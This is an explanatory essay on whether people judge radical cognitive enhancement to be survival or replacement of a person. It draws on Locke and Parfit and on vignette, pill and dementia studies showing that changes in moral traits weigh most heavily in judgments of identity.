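# When people count radical cognitive enhancement as survival rather than replacement

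## What it means to survive a change

Radical cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. No one has done it, but philosophers have argued for decades about what it would do to a person, including whether that person would still exist afterwards. The outcome is called *survival* if the original person still exists after the change, and *replacement* if the original person is gone and someone else exists in their place.

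How other people would see her is a separate question. Her family, her bank and a court would all have to treat the woman in the recovery room as either the same person or someone new. Psychologists have asked ordinary people such questions, mostly about brain injuries, transplants and dementia, and much less often about enhancement.

The answer could determine whether someone accepts an upgrade. A patient who expects the improved person to be a stranger has little selfish reason to go ahead. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has raised this worry. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he leaves aside the debate over whether moving a mind to a computer would preserve the person, and argues that the procedure is imprudent because no one can eliminate the risk of failure. His worry about radical enhancement is different. As *Weak transhumanism* summarises it, the enhanced person would find her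 earlier life boring and irrelevant, would forget it more easily, and would in effect kill off her past selves. Whether that amounts to death or to ordinary growing up depends on what "the same person" means.

### Two meanings of "the same"

*Numerical identity* is being one and the same individual over time. *Similarity*, which philosophers also call qualitative identity, is having many of the same qualities as before. Either can exist without the other. As Everett, Skorburg and Livingston point out in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, twins may be so alike that nobody can tell them apart, but they are still two people. If a body shop gives a car new doors and a new colour, another car of the same model would be more similar to the car as it was, but the repaired car is still the one the owner brought in.

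Debts are a good test of whether someone has survived a change, because a debt stays with the person who incurred it, however much that person changes. Everett and colleagues discuss a man called Jim who loses his moral conscience in an accident. Jim is now very unlike his old self, but it would be strange to conclude that he no longer owes any debts he had before the accident.

"She's a different person" can mean that someone is no longer like her earlier self or that she no longer exists. People usually mean the first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Identity* explains, someone who says it about a friend whose character has changed assumes that the friend existed before the change and still exists now. Asking whether she is still "the same person" in this everyday sense means asking what sort of person she has become, rather than whether she has survived. Researchers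 disagree about which of these questions participants are answering in experiments.

Similarity also differs from numerical identity in that it comes in degrees. As philosophers usually understand numerical identity, the woman in the recovery room either is the patient or isn't.

### What keeps a person in existence

The modern debate starts with John Locke. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke observes that an oak stays the same oak while its matter changes, because the same life continues in it. He thinks the same is true of a human being considered as an animal. But he defines a *person* as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. On his account, consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and a person's identity extends exactly as far back as their consciousness of past actions.

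In Locke's best-known case, a prince's soul, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler. Everyone else would take the resulting man for the cobbler, but Locke holds that he is the same *person* as the prince and answerable only for what the prince did. Locke calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that its purpose is to assign actions and their merit to somebody. He accepts the hard consequence that a man who has irretrievably forgotten part of his life is the same man who lived it, but not the same person. Punishing him for what he did then would be like punishing one twin for what the other did.

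This view runs into trouble if it is stated as a strict rule about memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the classic objection. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. Years later, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory rule, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. That cannot be right, because if the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, all three are the same person. The rule also implies that nobody exists during dreamless sleep.

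The usual repair is to count more than memory and to allow indirect links. Beliefs, intentions and character traits also carry over from one day to the next, each depending causally on how the person was before. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. *Psychological continuity* requires only an unbroken chain of overlapping direct links. Although no memory connects the old woman directly to the student, the two are psychologically continuous through the lawyer. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some view of this type.

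A continuity view easily accommodates gradual change. Drastic surgery in a single night is harder to accommodate, because someone has to decide how much continuity between the person before and the person after is enough for survival. Derek Parfit concedes in his 1971 paper *Personal Identity* that a continuity criterion would have to specify the amount.

Others hold the bodily view, on which a person persists as long as the same body or the same living organism does, whatever happens to the mind. This fits the ordinary thought that each of us was once a foetus. Psychological continuity views can't easily allow that, since a twelve-week foetus has no psychology to inherit. Brain transplants are harder for the bodily view to explain. If surgeons put Ann's brain into Beth's head, the person who wakes up will be sure she is Ann, but the bodily view implies that she is Beth with a new brain.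 Defenders reply that if a tumour would kill you unless surgeons replaced your brain with a donor's, it isn't obvious that you would fail to survive the operation, even though you would lose all your memories and plans. Applied to enhancement, the bodily view implies that someone whose living body carries on survives any change to her mind, however extreme, but that a program running on a computer would not be her, even if it reproduced her thoughts faithfully.

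Parfit asked whether survival, in the sense of numerical identity, is what we should care about. In his main case, surgeons divide his brain and house each half in a new body, and both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would have survived if only one half had been successfully transplanted. Since both transplants succeed, Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Yet he can't be numerically identical with both people, because they are two, and there is no reason to identify him with one rather than the other. He concludes that his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if neither of them is him. Regarding the operation as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan on the ground that taking it would kill you.

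Philosophers now use *what matters in survival* to mean the relation to a future person that gives us reason for self-regarding concern. A crude test is to suppose that some future person will be in terrible pain unless somebody pays today, and to ask who has a purely selfish reason to pay. Parfit's answer depends on psychological links, which come in degrees. He illustrates this by imagining two people fusing into one. One likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, and the resulting person has both tastes and both plans. Conflicting desires cancel out, or the stronger one remains in a weakened form. The outcome is not clearly either survival or death. Parfit adds that only the very self-satisfied would regard losing some of their characteristics and desires as death, since plenty of people welcome treatments that have that effect.

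Parfit suggests that we could talk about our own lives in the same way, so that after a marked change of character or loss of memory, a person might say that "an earlier self" did something. The speaker would then partly decide how far back "I" reaches. Many philosophers disagree and hold that identity itself is what matters. If Parfit is right, though, a patient who learns that the enhanced person will not strictly be her could still have much of the usual reason to look forward to waking up. She could also have less reason than she thought, even if the enhanced person will be her.

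### Radical enhancement and uploading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) uses a working definition of enhancement as biomedical intervention to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement, which takes significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", from radical enhancement, which takes them to levels that "greatly exceed" what is currently possible. Blackford quotes both definitions in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), along with Agar's explanation that radical enhancement would dramatically exceed the intellect of Albert Einstein, the sprinting of Usain Bolt or the 122-year lifespan of Jeanne Calment. Genetic modification that made someone about as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate. One of Agar's examples of radical cognitive enhancement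 is an implant that multiplies intellectual capacity a thousandfold.

Agar admits that the border of radical enhancement is vague, and the word "currently" in his definition makes it shift over time. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that computers have already raised our intellectual capabilities far beyond what anyone could have managed in the eighteenth century. This objection seems to stretch the definition, since a computer on a desk arguably leaves its owner's own abilities about the same. Clear cases are enough here. It matters more that Agar defines radical enhancement only by the size of the gain, so an intervention can count as radical whether it leaves memory and character alone or wrecks both.

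*Uploading* is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Chalmers (2014) describes two routes in *Mind Uploading*. In one, artificial parts gradually replace parts of the brain. In the other, technicians scan the brain, load the result into a computer and then enhance it. It helps to distinguish uploading from enhancement, because a person could be uploaded without becoming cleverer or enhanced without a computer. Some writers nevertheless class uploading as a kind of radical enhancement.

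"Transfer" and "copying" also suggest different things. Agar describes uploading as a process that purportedly transfers minds, and identities with them. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, a survey of 1,007 people, defines it as the digital *copying* of a brain and mind, and adds that it could in theory let someone "live forever". A transfer suggests that the mind moves, but a copy can exist alongside its original, which makes the case look like Parfit's division. Many continuity theorists deal with division by adding that a person survives only if there is no second candidate. If copying a brain state counts as psychological continuity, this rule implies that someone would cease to exist the moment a perfect copy of her brain state appeared in another brain, even though nobody had touched her, which few people find easy to believe.

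### How a vignette study works

Researchers mostly use *vignette studies* to find out what people think about such cases. They write two or more versions of a short story that differ in one feature, give each version to a different group of participants, and ask everyone the same question. If the average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the feature probably caused the difference.

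Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports an experiment on whether people think a man survives a drastic change in character. John volunteers for a research programme that stores his brain scans, genetic material and personal memories, and only the volunteer himself may have his data destroyed. After a car accident, surgeons transplant part of another brain into the patient. In one version, John was extremely kind before the accident and the man who wakes up is extremely cruel. In the other, the change is from cruel to kind. In both versions, the man who wakes up asks for John's data to be destroyed. Participants read the views of two onlookers. Art thinks the man is still John, though changed in some respects, and so may have the data destroyed. Bart thinks John no longer exists and a different person is making the request, so the man may not have it destroyed.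 Participants marked their view on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Art) to 7 (full agreement with Bart).

The average was 2.77 when John improved and 3.80 when he got worse. The finding is this difference of about one point, which is larger than chance alone would usually produce. But both averages fall on Art's side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants who read about the kind man turned cruel were, on average, close to undecided and did not side with the view that John was gone. The question also ties identity to a permission, so a participant who thought the man was still John, but that kind John's wishes deserved protection, had no good answer to choose.

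An agreement scale measures how much someone agrees with a statement, not how much of John is left. A participant who marks 4 may be unsure, may think both onlookers have a point, or may have noticed that "same person" has two meanings. An average is even harder to interpret, because a mean of 4 could come from a group in which everyone chose 4 or one in which half chose 1 and half chose 7. Answers in Tobia's study were well spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups.

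Other studies use a slider that runs from 0% to 100% change, which is better suited to a matter of degree and lets researchers rank changes against one another. By ranking many kinds of change, they found the *moral self effect*, in which changes to moral traits lower "same person" ratings more than other mental changes do. But no point on the slider marks where the person stops existing. If identity is all-or-nothing, someone who sets the slider at 50% could hardly mean that half of John has died. They may mean that he is half as much like himself as he used to be or, if they think as Parfit does, that half of what matters has survived. A midpoint answer on either instrument therefore doesn't show that the respondent thinks John has been replaced.

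### Ana's upgrade

An invented case lets us hold the enhancement fixed and vary what comes with it. Ana is close to her sister and is still paying off a bank loan. A clinic offers her an upgrade that would raise her reasoning ability far beyond that of any human who has ever lived. The case has three versions.

The *plain upgrade* increases Ana's cognitive ability and changes nothing else. She would wake up with the same memories, tastes and affections, but she could do in an afternoon what used to take her years. Would that person still be Ana, or is a gain that large enough by itself to replace her with someone else?

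The *memory-erasing upgrade* brings the same gain but erases Ana's personal memories. The woman who wakes up would be as warm as Ana was, but she would not remember Ana's childhood, sister or visit to the clinic. People might see her as Ana without a past or as a new person in Ana's body.

The *indifference upgrade* would leave Ana with all her memories but remove her concern for other people. She would know who her sister was and remember what they had been through together, but none of it would matter to her. Would she still be Ana, only colder and still responsible for her debts, or would Ana no longer exist?

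## Which traits people tie to identity

Two of Ana's three upgrades have close counterparts in published experiments. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked Americans about a man who loses his memories, a man who loses his conscience, and people who go through more than a hundred smaller changes, including a few modest gains in ability. Nobody becomes radically cleverer, so the plain upgrade has no counterpart. The experiments are still a fair test of whether people react mainly to the size of a mental change. If people do, they would probably count even the plain upgrade as replacement.

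If identity depends on how much of the mind changes, damage to basic functions such as perception should harm it most, because so much else relies on them. A follower of Locke would expect memory to matter most. Some psychologists had argued that identity rests on whatever makes a person distinctive, which would favour memories and tastes, since these vary so much between people. Strohminger and Nichols expected morality to matter more than any of these.

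### A patient with one thing missing

Their first study adapts a story from earlier experiments on brain transplants and memory. Jim, an accountant in Chicago, has a car accident in 2049, and surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. Each of the 148 participants read one of five endings. In the control ending, tests show that Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the other four, he has lost one thing but otherwise thinks and acts as before: the ability to recognise objects, all of his desires, all memories from before the accident, or his moral conscience, so that he can't judge right from wrong and isn't moved by other people's suffering.

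Participants then rated the statement that the transplant recipient is still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral. Ratings averaged 2.3 for the control ending and 2.7 for the loss of object recognition, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 3.7 for both amnesia and the loss of desires, and 4.8 for the loss of conscience.

This result clearly favours morality. It also counts against the idea that the size of the change is what matters, since a man who can't recognise a cup or a door has a serious disability. But the average of 4.8 is less than one point past neutral, so people who read the worst ending leaned only slightly towards denying that the patient was Jim. Under a strict memory rule, Jim would not survive total amnesia, but the average response to that ending was just on the "still Jim" side.

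In the control ending, Jim's mind has not changed, yet the average was 2.3 rather than 1, perhaps because some participants were uneasy about the new brain tissue. Compared with that ending, losing his conscience raised the average by 2.5 points and losing his memories raised it by 1.4.

Participants also explained their answers in writing. Among those who read about the loss of conscience, 61% said that morality itself gives a person his identity. Only 34% said the equivalent about memory in the amnesia version, and 23% about desires. Some of the others thought the loss mattered because of what it would lead to. One participant reasoned that a man who remembered nothing he had learned while growing up "would have a different character/personality" and so would be a different person. In the story, the patient thinks and acts as before apart from the amnesia, but the participant evidently,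 and understandably, didn't accept that.

In any experiment on enhancement, participants may imagine changes that the researcher has ruled out. Even if they are told that Ana's upgrade affects only her reasoning ability, they may assume that someone so much cleverer would also become cold or bored with her family, and base their answers on that assumption.

### Pills, souls and reincarnation

In their second study, Strohminger and Nichols replaced surgery with pills that each permanently remove one trait and leave everything else alone. They listed 62 traits on a single page, and 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking each pill, using a slider from 0% ("They're the same person as before") to 100% ("They're completely different now"). People who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the traits into categories.

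Removing a moral trait produced an average rating of 60.7%, compared with 51.8% for personality traits such as shyness, 40.4% for desires and preferences, 39.2% for memories and 37.7% for perception. The last three were too close to rank.

Seven of the twelve moral traits on the list were faults, such as criminality or being a jerk, so a pill that removed them would have improved the person. A pill that removes psychopathy received the highest rating of all, 73.6%. People can therefore see a moral change as large even when it is welcome, though they tend to see changes for the worse as a greater break in identity.

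Ratings of individual changes don't always follow the category averages. Losing traumatic memories scored 65.5%, above ten of the twelve moral traits, including empathy for the suffering of others (64.3%). Losing one's shyness (57.3%) scored slightly above losing one's politeness (56.4%). Participants also disagreed widely, with standard deviations of about 30 points on most items. The moral self effect is a robust difference between averages, so it doesn't imply that every moral change outranks every nonmoral one, or that everyone ranks them the same way.

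The next two studies instead take the person's survival as given and measure which traits people think survive with him. In one, 318 participants imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body that had none of his original traits, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each trait would come along. Moral traits averaged 4.73, memories 4.21, desires 4.14, perceptual traits 2.36 and bodily traits 2.19. The pattern was the same whether or not participants believed in souls. This suggests that people can reason about a premise they think is false, as they would have to do with uploading or a thousandfold gain in intellect.

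The other study is the first to provide evidence about intelligence. It asked 118 participants to imagine that someone had been reincarnated with their "true self" (who they really are deep down) intact, though some superficial traits might have changed. Participants then saw ten pairs of traits, each with one moral and one non-moral trait, and chose the one more likely to have survived. They chose "honest" in 89.0% of the trials in which it appeared and "smart" in 38.1%. They chose even the least popular moral trait, "wholesome", more often (58.5%) than the most popular non-moral trait, "creative" (46.6%).

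Participants chose compassion and wholesomeness more often than intelligence and creativity, even though people had earlier rated intelligence and creativity as more desirable. This suggests that participants weren't simply picking the more desirable traits, and that people can value intelligence highly without thinking of it as the part of someone that has to survive.

Ana can take some comfort from this, but the study's format limits how much. It compared "smart" only with moral traits, and "smart" came second among the ten non-moral ones, ahead of "funny", "outgoing" and "ambitious". The 38.1% therefore means that people usually chose moral traits over intelligence, not that they think intelligence is superficial. In the pill study, losing one's knowledge of maths scored 44.5%, well above losing the ability to play the piano (29.5%). Strohminger and Nichols suggest that maths knowledge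 matters moderately because people associate it with intelligence.

### An old friend who plans better

The fifth study comes closest to enhancement. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, when he was 25. The friend had changed in 56 ways, including some improvements in mental ability. Participants rated how much each change affected his true self, from no impact (0%) to complete alteration (100%).

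| Change in the friend since age 25 | Average effect on his true self |
|---|---|
| Racist | 74.1% |
| Rude | 65.7% |
| Humble (the lowest-rated moral change) | 54.3% |
| Forgetful | 47.1% |
| Worse attention span | 44.6% |
| Better at planning ahead | 39.2% |
| Remembers experiences more vividly | 38.1% |
| Knows the meaning of more words | 34.3% |
| Better at multitasking | 32.2% |
| Knows how to speak French | 32.1% |
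| Likes vegetables | 26.9% |
| Sharpened night vision | 19.0% |

Moral changes averaged 62.3%, compared with 38.1% for changes in basic cognition, which covers attention, planning and learning. Gains in ability scored in the thirties, only slightly higher than starting to like vegetables. Every moral change, good or bad, scored higher than every other change on the list.

The moral changes in this comparison may be larger than the cognitive ones. Becoming a racist, for example, is more drastic than getting better at multitasking. The design doesn't make the changes equal in size, and it's not obvious how any design could. But size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because rudeness is a fairly minor vice and still scored twice as high as better multitasking.

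The effect of radical enhancement can't be estimated by treating it as a long list of such gains and adding up their ratings. The five gains from planning to French add up to 176% on a scale that stops at 100%. By the same method, a friend who had come to like classical music (35.6%), cooking (33.5%), talk radio (29.3%) and vegetables would be at 125%, or more than completely altered, which is clearly wrong. Part of each rating seems to be a minimum that people give any change. Even a new hatred of gardening scored 18.5%, probably because people who see a slider and a change feel they ought to move it a bit. Adding the ratings counts that minimum every time. Changes also overlap, since someone who plans better will probably juggle tasks better too, and participants never judged two changes together.

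Extrapolating from a single rating to larger changes is no safer. The item describes the friend as "better at planning ahead" without specifying how much better, and participants presumably pictured the sort of improvement a sensible 65-year-old might show over his 25-year-old self. Suppose he could now plan a thousand times better than any human. The rating might stay near 39% if people care only about which ability has changed. It might instead rise steadily with the size of the gain, or stay flat up to some point and then rise sharply once the friend no longer seemed human. A single rating for a modest improvement is compatible with all three possibilities.

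Participants in this study also estimated how common each change is, and the rarer they thought a change was, the less they thought it affected the true self. If that pattern continued, the novelty of Ana's upgrade wouldn't make people less likely to think she survived it. But the study compared changes like colour blindness and thriftiness in old age, and an upgrade that no one has ever had is far outside that range.

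*Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) replicated the basic result and added comparisons of morality with ideology and religion. The replication atlas on FORRT's page for *The essential moral self* lists it as the only recorded attempt and marks it as successful, which means that the effect appeared again but not necessarily at full strength. A related finding, that people see moral improvements as reflecting the true self more than moral deteriorations, also replicated, but with an effect size of 0.20 compared with 0.39 in the original, according to FORRT's page for *Value Judgments and the True Self*. Critics have concentrated on what participants mean by "the same person", which asking the same questions again can't settle.

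### Why morality might matter so much

Strohminger and Nichols think people tie identity to moral character because of its role in relationships. One of the main reasons to tell people apart is to keep track of who makes a good friend, partner or business associate, and moral character is the best guide to that. If Jim can no longer tell right from wrong, everyone who deals with him has to reconsider their relationship with him, whereas if he only can't recognise a teapot, his friends can help him. Strohminger and Nichols apply the same reasoning to Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron bar went through his brain and left him impulsive and foul-tempered. They suspect his friends would have seen him as the same person if the injury had only made him forget how to lay railroad ties.

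The best evidence for this in Strohminger and Nichols's data comes from memory. Losing memories scored 39.2% on average, but the scores varied widely by type of memory. Losing traumatic memories scored 65.5%, and losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53.4%. Forgetting commutes to work scored 21.7%, lower than any of the perceptual changes, including a pill that cures nearsightedness (32.0%). As Strohminger and Nichols put it, people seem to think that a pair of glasses threatens identity more than the loss of a whole tract of experience. Locke's theory doesn't explain why some memories matter more than others, since a commute is as much a part of one's past consciousness as a birthday.

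Another pill, which removes the ability to recognise celebrities, scored 18.9%, while one that removes the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0%. Both cause the same type of deficit, but the second would severely damage family relationships.

The social account fits these ratings well, but it isn't the only one that does. Traumatic memories rate highest, and many traumas are not especially social. An account based on emotional weight would explain their rating, along with those for parents and loved ones. People may also assume that someone who loses a traumatic memory loses the fear and guardedness that came with it, in which case the rating is partly about personality. Losing the ability to recognise one's family is also worse than failing to recognise an actor. Memory for social life clearly rates high, but these ratings don't show whether that is because it is social.

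The two kinds of evidence conflict on the memory-erasing upgrade. Jim lost all his memories from before his accident, and the average participant still counted him as Jim, though narrowly. But Ana would wake up not knowing her sister, and the closest item in the pill study got one of the highest scores. Jim's story never mentions a family, and participants might have answered differently if his wife had been sitting by the bed.

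### Families of people with dementia

Some philosophers distrust any conclusion that rests on brain transplants or personality pills, because neither exists. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, argues that our concept of a person developed around the facts of this world, so we learn little about real people from intuitions about cases that contradict those facts. This objection doesn't apply to dementia, which is real and common.

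Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, used online support groups to survey 248 friends and relatives of patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often damages moral behaviour, leaving people dishonest, inappropriate or without empathy. Alzheimer's disease (114 patients) is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58 patients), mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

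One of the four questions about perceived identity was how much the patient was still "the same person underneath", rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average ratings were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Severity doesn't explain this order, because relatives reported about the same loss of everyday functioning in all three diseases.

Even relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia gave moderate ratings on average. When asked whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time), they averaged 2.30. In an earlier case report, one patient's wife said it was as if a different person had crawled into his skin. The survey suggests that many relatives feel something like this some of the time, about someone they still partly recognise.

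Patients with the same diagnosis have different mixtures of symptoms, so Strohminger and Nichols also used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each symptom predicts perceived identity change when the others are held fixed. On a standardised scale where 0 means no link and larger numbers mean stronger links, moral change had a strength of 0.73 across all three diseases. Aphasia, the loss of language, was second at 0.15. Amnesia, depression and change in non-moral personality traits were all close to zero.

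That last result deserves more attention in discussions of enhancement because the non-moral traits included intelligence, creativity, curiosity and imagination. Relatives rated how much each trait had changed since the disease began, and taken together, these changes did not predict whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. This is the only evidence so far on large changes in the abilities of real people. However, it mostly concerns losses, and intelligence was grouped with fourteen other traits, including humour and sociability, so the combined measure could have missed an effect of intelligence alone.

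The result for memory is also a little less secure than it looks. Among Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the only reliable predictor, at a little over 0.5. Amnesia came out at 0.28, and if there were no real link, chance would produce one that strong about one time in ten. In a group of 114, a moderate effect can easily miss the usual threshold for significance. Memory loss seems to matter less to relatives than moral change, but these results don't show that it doesn't matter.

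The survey also measured how much the relative's relationship with the patient had deteriorated. Moral change strongly predicted deterioration (0.59), but the direct link fell to almost nothing (0.06) once the model included perceived identity change. Strohminger and Nichols interpret this to mean that a change in the patient's character makes the relative feel that this is no longer the same person, which then damages the relationship.

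The researchers also tested the opposite order, in which a failing marriage makes the patient seem like someone else, and found that it fitted less well. But a single survey taken at one time is a weak basis for choosing between the two. The same person also supplied every rating, so an exhausted, angry wife may well give low ratings to her husband's kindness, to how much he seems like himself and to their marriage.

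### Shared beliefs and friendships

If people judge identity by how a change affects relationships, they should expect damage to a relationship first and judge identity second. The dementia study found the opposite order. *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young, 2017) tested this simplest version of the relationship explanation by comparing widely shared moral beliefs, such as beliefs about whether murder is wrong, with controversial ones, such as beliefs about abortion. Someone who changes their mind about murder will lose many more friends than someone who changes their mind about abortion.

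In the first study, 103 adults imagined a pill that changed one thing about them, or about a stranger called Chris, and rated the change on a slider from 0% to 100%. Their ratings for themselves averaged 41% for a change in widely shared moral beliefs, 36% for memories, 35% for controversial moral beliefs and 28% for preferences. The ratings for Chris were nearly identical. In a second study of 266 adults, ratings averaged 49% for widely shared moral beliefs and about 40% for both controversial moral beliefs and memories.

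Moral beliefs do not always matter more to identity than memories. People judged that changing someone's view on abortion affected identity no more than changing a memory did. Widely shared moral beliefs reliably mattered more than memories in the second study, but not in the first. Heiphetz and colleagues suggest that beliefs may matter less than traits, since a person can think stealing is fine without being a thief. The memory pills were also milder than those in earlier studies, altering how the person remembers an event without erasing it, which makes it more surprising that memories mattered so much.

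A third study, with 115 adults, tested two possible reasons for this difference. Participants rated how important each belief was to them and how much changing it would affect their relationships with others in their community. Widely shared beliefs scored 17 to 18 points higher than controversial ones for identity change. Adjusting for the expected effect on relationships cut the gap to about 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for importance instead cut it to about 10 points, which was still significant. Heiphetz and colleagues conclude that relationships explain the difference and importance doesn't. That seems too strong, because the two adjusted gaps differ by only about 2 points.

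Their second study also suggests that it matters how much a person cares about the traits that change. Some participants learned that the drug had changed only parts of Chris that Chris cared about very deeply, and others that it had changed only parts Chris didn't care much about. The items were otherwise the same. The average change was 50% in the first group and 40% in the second. A change in reasoning might therefore matter more for a mathematician who has built her life around how she thinks than for someone who has never given it much thought.

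Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Who am I?*, asked similar questions of 62 children aged 8 to 10 at a museum, who answered by pointing at one of five stick figures of increasing size. Like adults, the children thought people would change more if they changed a widely shared moral belief, such as one about hitting, than if they changed their minds about whether a kind lie is acceptable. But the children did not reliably separate widely shared moral beliefs from memories, and they thought changes in memories and preferences mattered more than did one of the two adult groups. Children seem to give shared moral beliefs special weight before adolescence, but they may take longer to learn to give other traits less.

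In a follow-up study, 170 adults read about people whose moral beliefs had switched, for instance from thinking that stealing is wrong to thinking that it is okay, or the reverse. They rated how much each person had changed and how much the switch would change who wanted to be friends with that person. The two ratings were correlated. The answers fitted a model in which expected changes in friendship lead people to judge that identity has changed, and also a model in which that judgment leads them to expect changes in friendship. Heiphetz and colleagues accept both and suggest that people may believe both. The 27 children in the follow-up showed no such link, but the sample was too small to tell whether one exists.

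The relationship explanation is therefore well supported as a claim about correlation. The changes people expect to upset relationships are mostly the ones they think alter a person. Which judgment comes first is unresolved, and there may be no single answer. The explanation was originally suggested to account for why people's concept of identity is so sensitive to moral character, and it could be right about that even if nobody considers Jim's relationships before answering.

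If this explanation is right, Ana's sister would pay less attention to how clever Ana becomes than to whether she still calls, keeps her promises and minds when someone is hurt. After the indifference upgrade, Ana would do none of these things. After the plain upgrade she would still do them, as long as better reasoning doesn't change what she cares about. Agar doubts this, because he thinks a radically enhanced person would find her earlier life boring and irrelevant. People who share his expectation may judge that Ana is gone even though the clinic altered only her reasoning, because they would expect her to stop answering her sister's calls.

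## Why changes for the better count as less of a break

Jim lost his conscience, and many patients with frontotemporal dementia lose their tact and sympathy. Findings about such losses may not carry over to enhancement, which is supposed to make people better. If people treat a gain as less of a break than an equally large loss, studies of brain damage will make enhancement look more threatening to identity than it is. People do seem to judge that moral improvement preserves identity better than moral deterioration, a pattern called the *direction-of-change effect*. It is much less clear that the same holds for gains in ability.

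### Phineas Gage in reverse

Philosophers and scientists often cite Phineas Gage as evidence that a big enough change in personality ends one person and begins another. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that Gage's change was also for the worse. If his brain injury had turned a cruel man into a kind one, his friends might have said that he was still Gage and had found his better self.

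To test this, Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and the man who survives it is extremely cruel. In the other, Phineas is extremely cruel and the man who survives is extremely kind. Participants rated whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks the man is still Phineas, or Bart, who thinks Phineas has died, on the same 7-point scale as in Tobia's later study of John and his research data. Answers averaged 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse.

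The gap was wider in Tobia's study of John, but the question about Phineas is the better test of whether people think the man survived, because it doesn't mention rights or permissions.

Psychologists often describe the size of such a gap with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. It is 0.36 for Phineas and 0.52 for John. If you picked one reader of each Phineas story at random, the one who read about the kind man turning cruel would lean further towards Bart about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories made no difference. For John, the figure is about 64%. So the direction of the change matters, but not very much. All four averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, which means that even when the kind man turned cruel, the average reader still leaned towards saying he was Phineas.

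Tobia also reversed a well-known case of Parfit's. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, because if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he no longer exists. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. In the reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and the older man wants them to have it. Among another 140 participants, answers averaged 3.63 for Parfit's version and 2.85 for the reversed one. This question was also tied to a practical one, whether the older man can release his wife from her promise. The reversed story describes an improvement only for people who think the peasants should get the land.

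Tobia sees two ways to respond to these results. One is to say that the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, which would make intuitions about Gage and the Russian poor evidence about identity, since direction helps to produce them. The other is to say that direction matters, and then explain why the cruel Phineas still seems to be his mother's son and to owe his old taxes. Tobia doesn't choose between them, and says he doesn't share the intuition that Gage was replaced.

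Both responses assume that the two changes are equally large. The philosopher Vilius Dranseika questioned this in the discussion of The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*. If people expect characters to improve over a lifetime, a change for the worse may look bigger because it goes against the expected course. Dranseika compares it to a moving body, which takes more force to turn around than to speed up. People would then still be judging by the size of the change. Dranseika had run a small pilot study that asked how big the personality change was, but ratings were so high for both versions that any difference would have been hard to see. A story with a milder change might settle whether people see the change for the worse as bigger.

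### Other countries, and lawyers

Dranseika later led a cross-cultural replication of the study about John's data. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the asymmetry appeared among ordinary people in a wide range of cultures, but gives no figures. Two people who worked on the replication also co-wrote that paper. The range of cultures matters because most research on identity judgments has used Western, and usually American, participants.

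The replication also included lawyers from several countries. Like the other participants, they were more willing to say that the patient was still John if he had improved. But they tended to say so whichever way he had changed, and they were more likely than laypeople to protect his right to withdraw from the research. Earp and colleagues suggest that a legal concept of personhood may explain this. They contrast the lawyers with a "paternalistic" public that would deny the right to a man who had turned cruel. That overstates the result of the original study, where the average response of 3.80 slightly favored letting him destroy the data.

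The lawyers' answers are hard to interpret. A lawyer might side with Art only because they think patients keep their rights through any change of personality. This may not matter in practice, since a bank's legal department would probably still treat Ana as its customer after the indifference upgrade, even if her sister had come to think of her as someone else.

### A good self underneath

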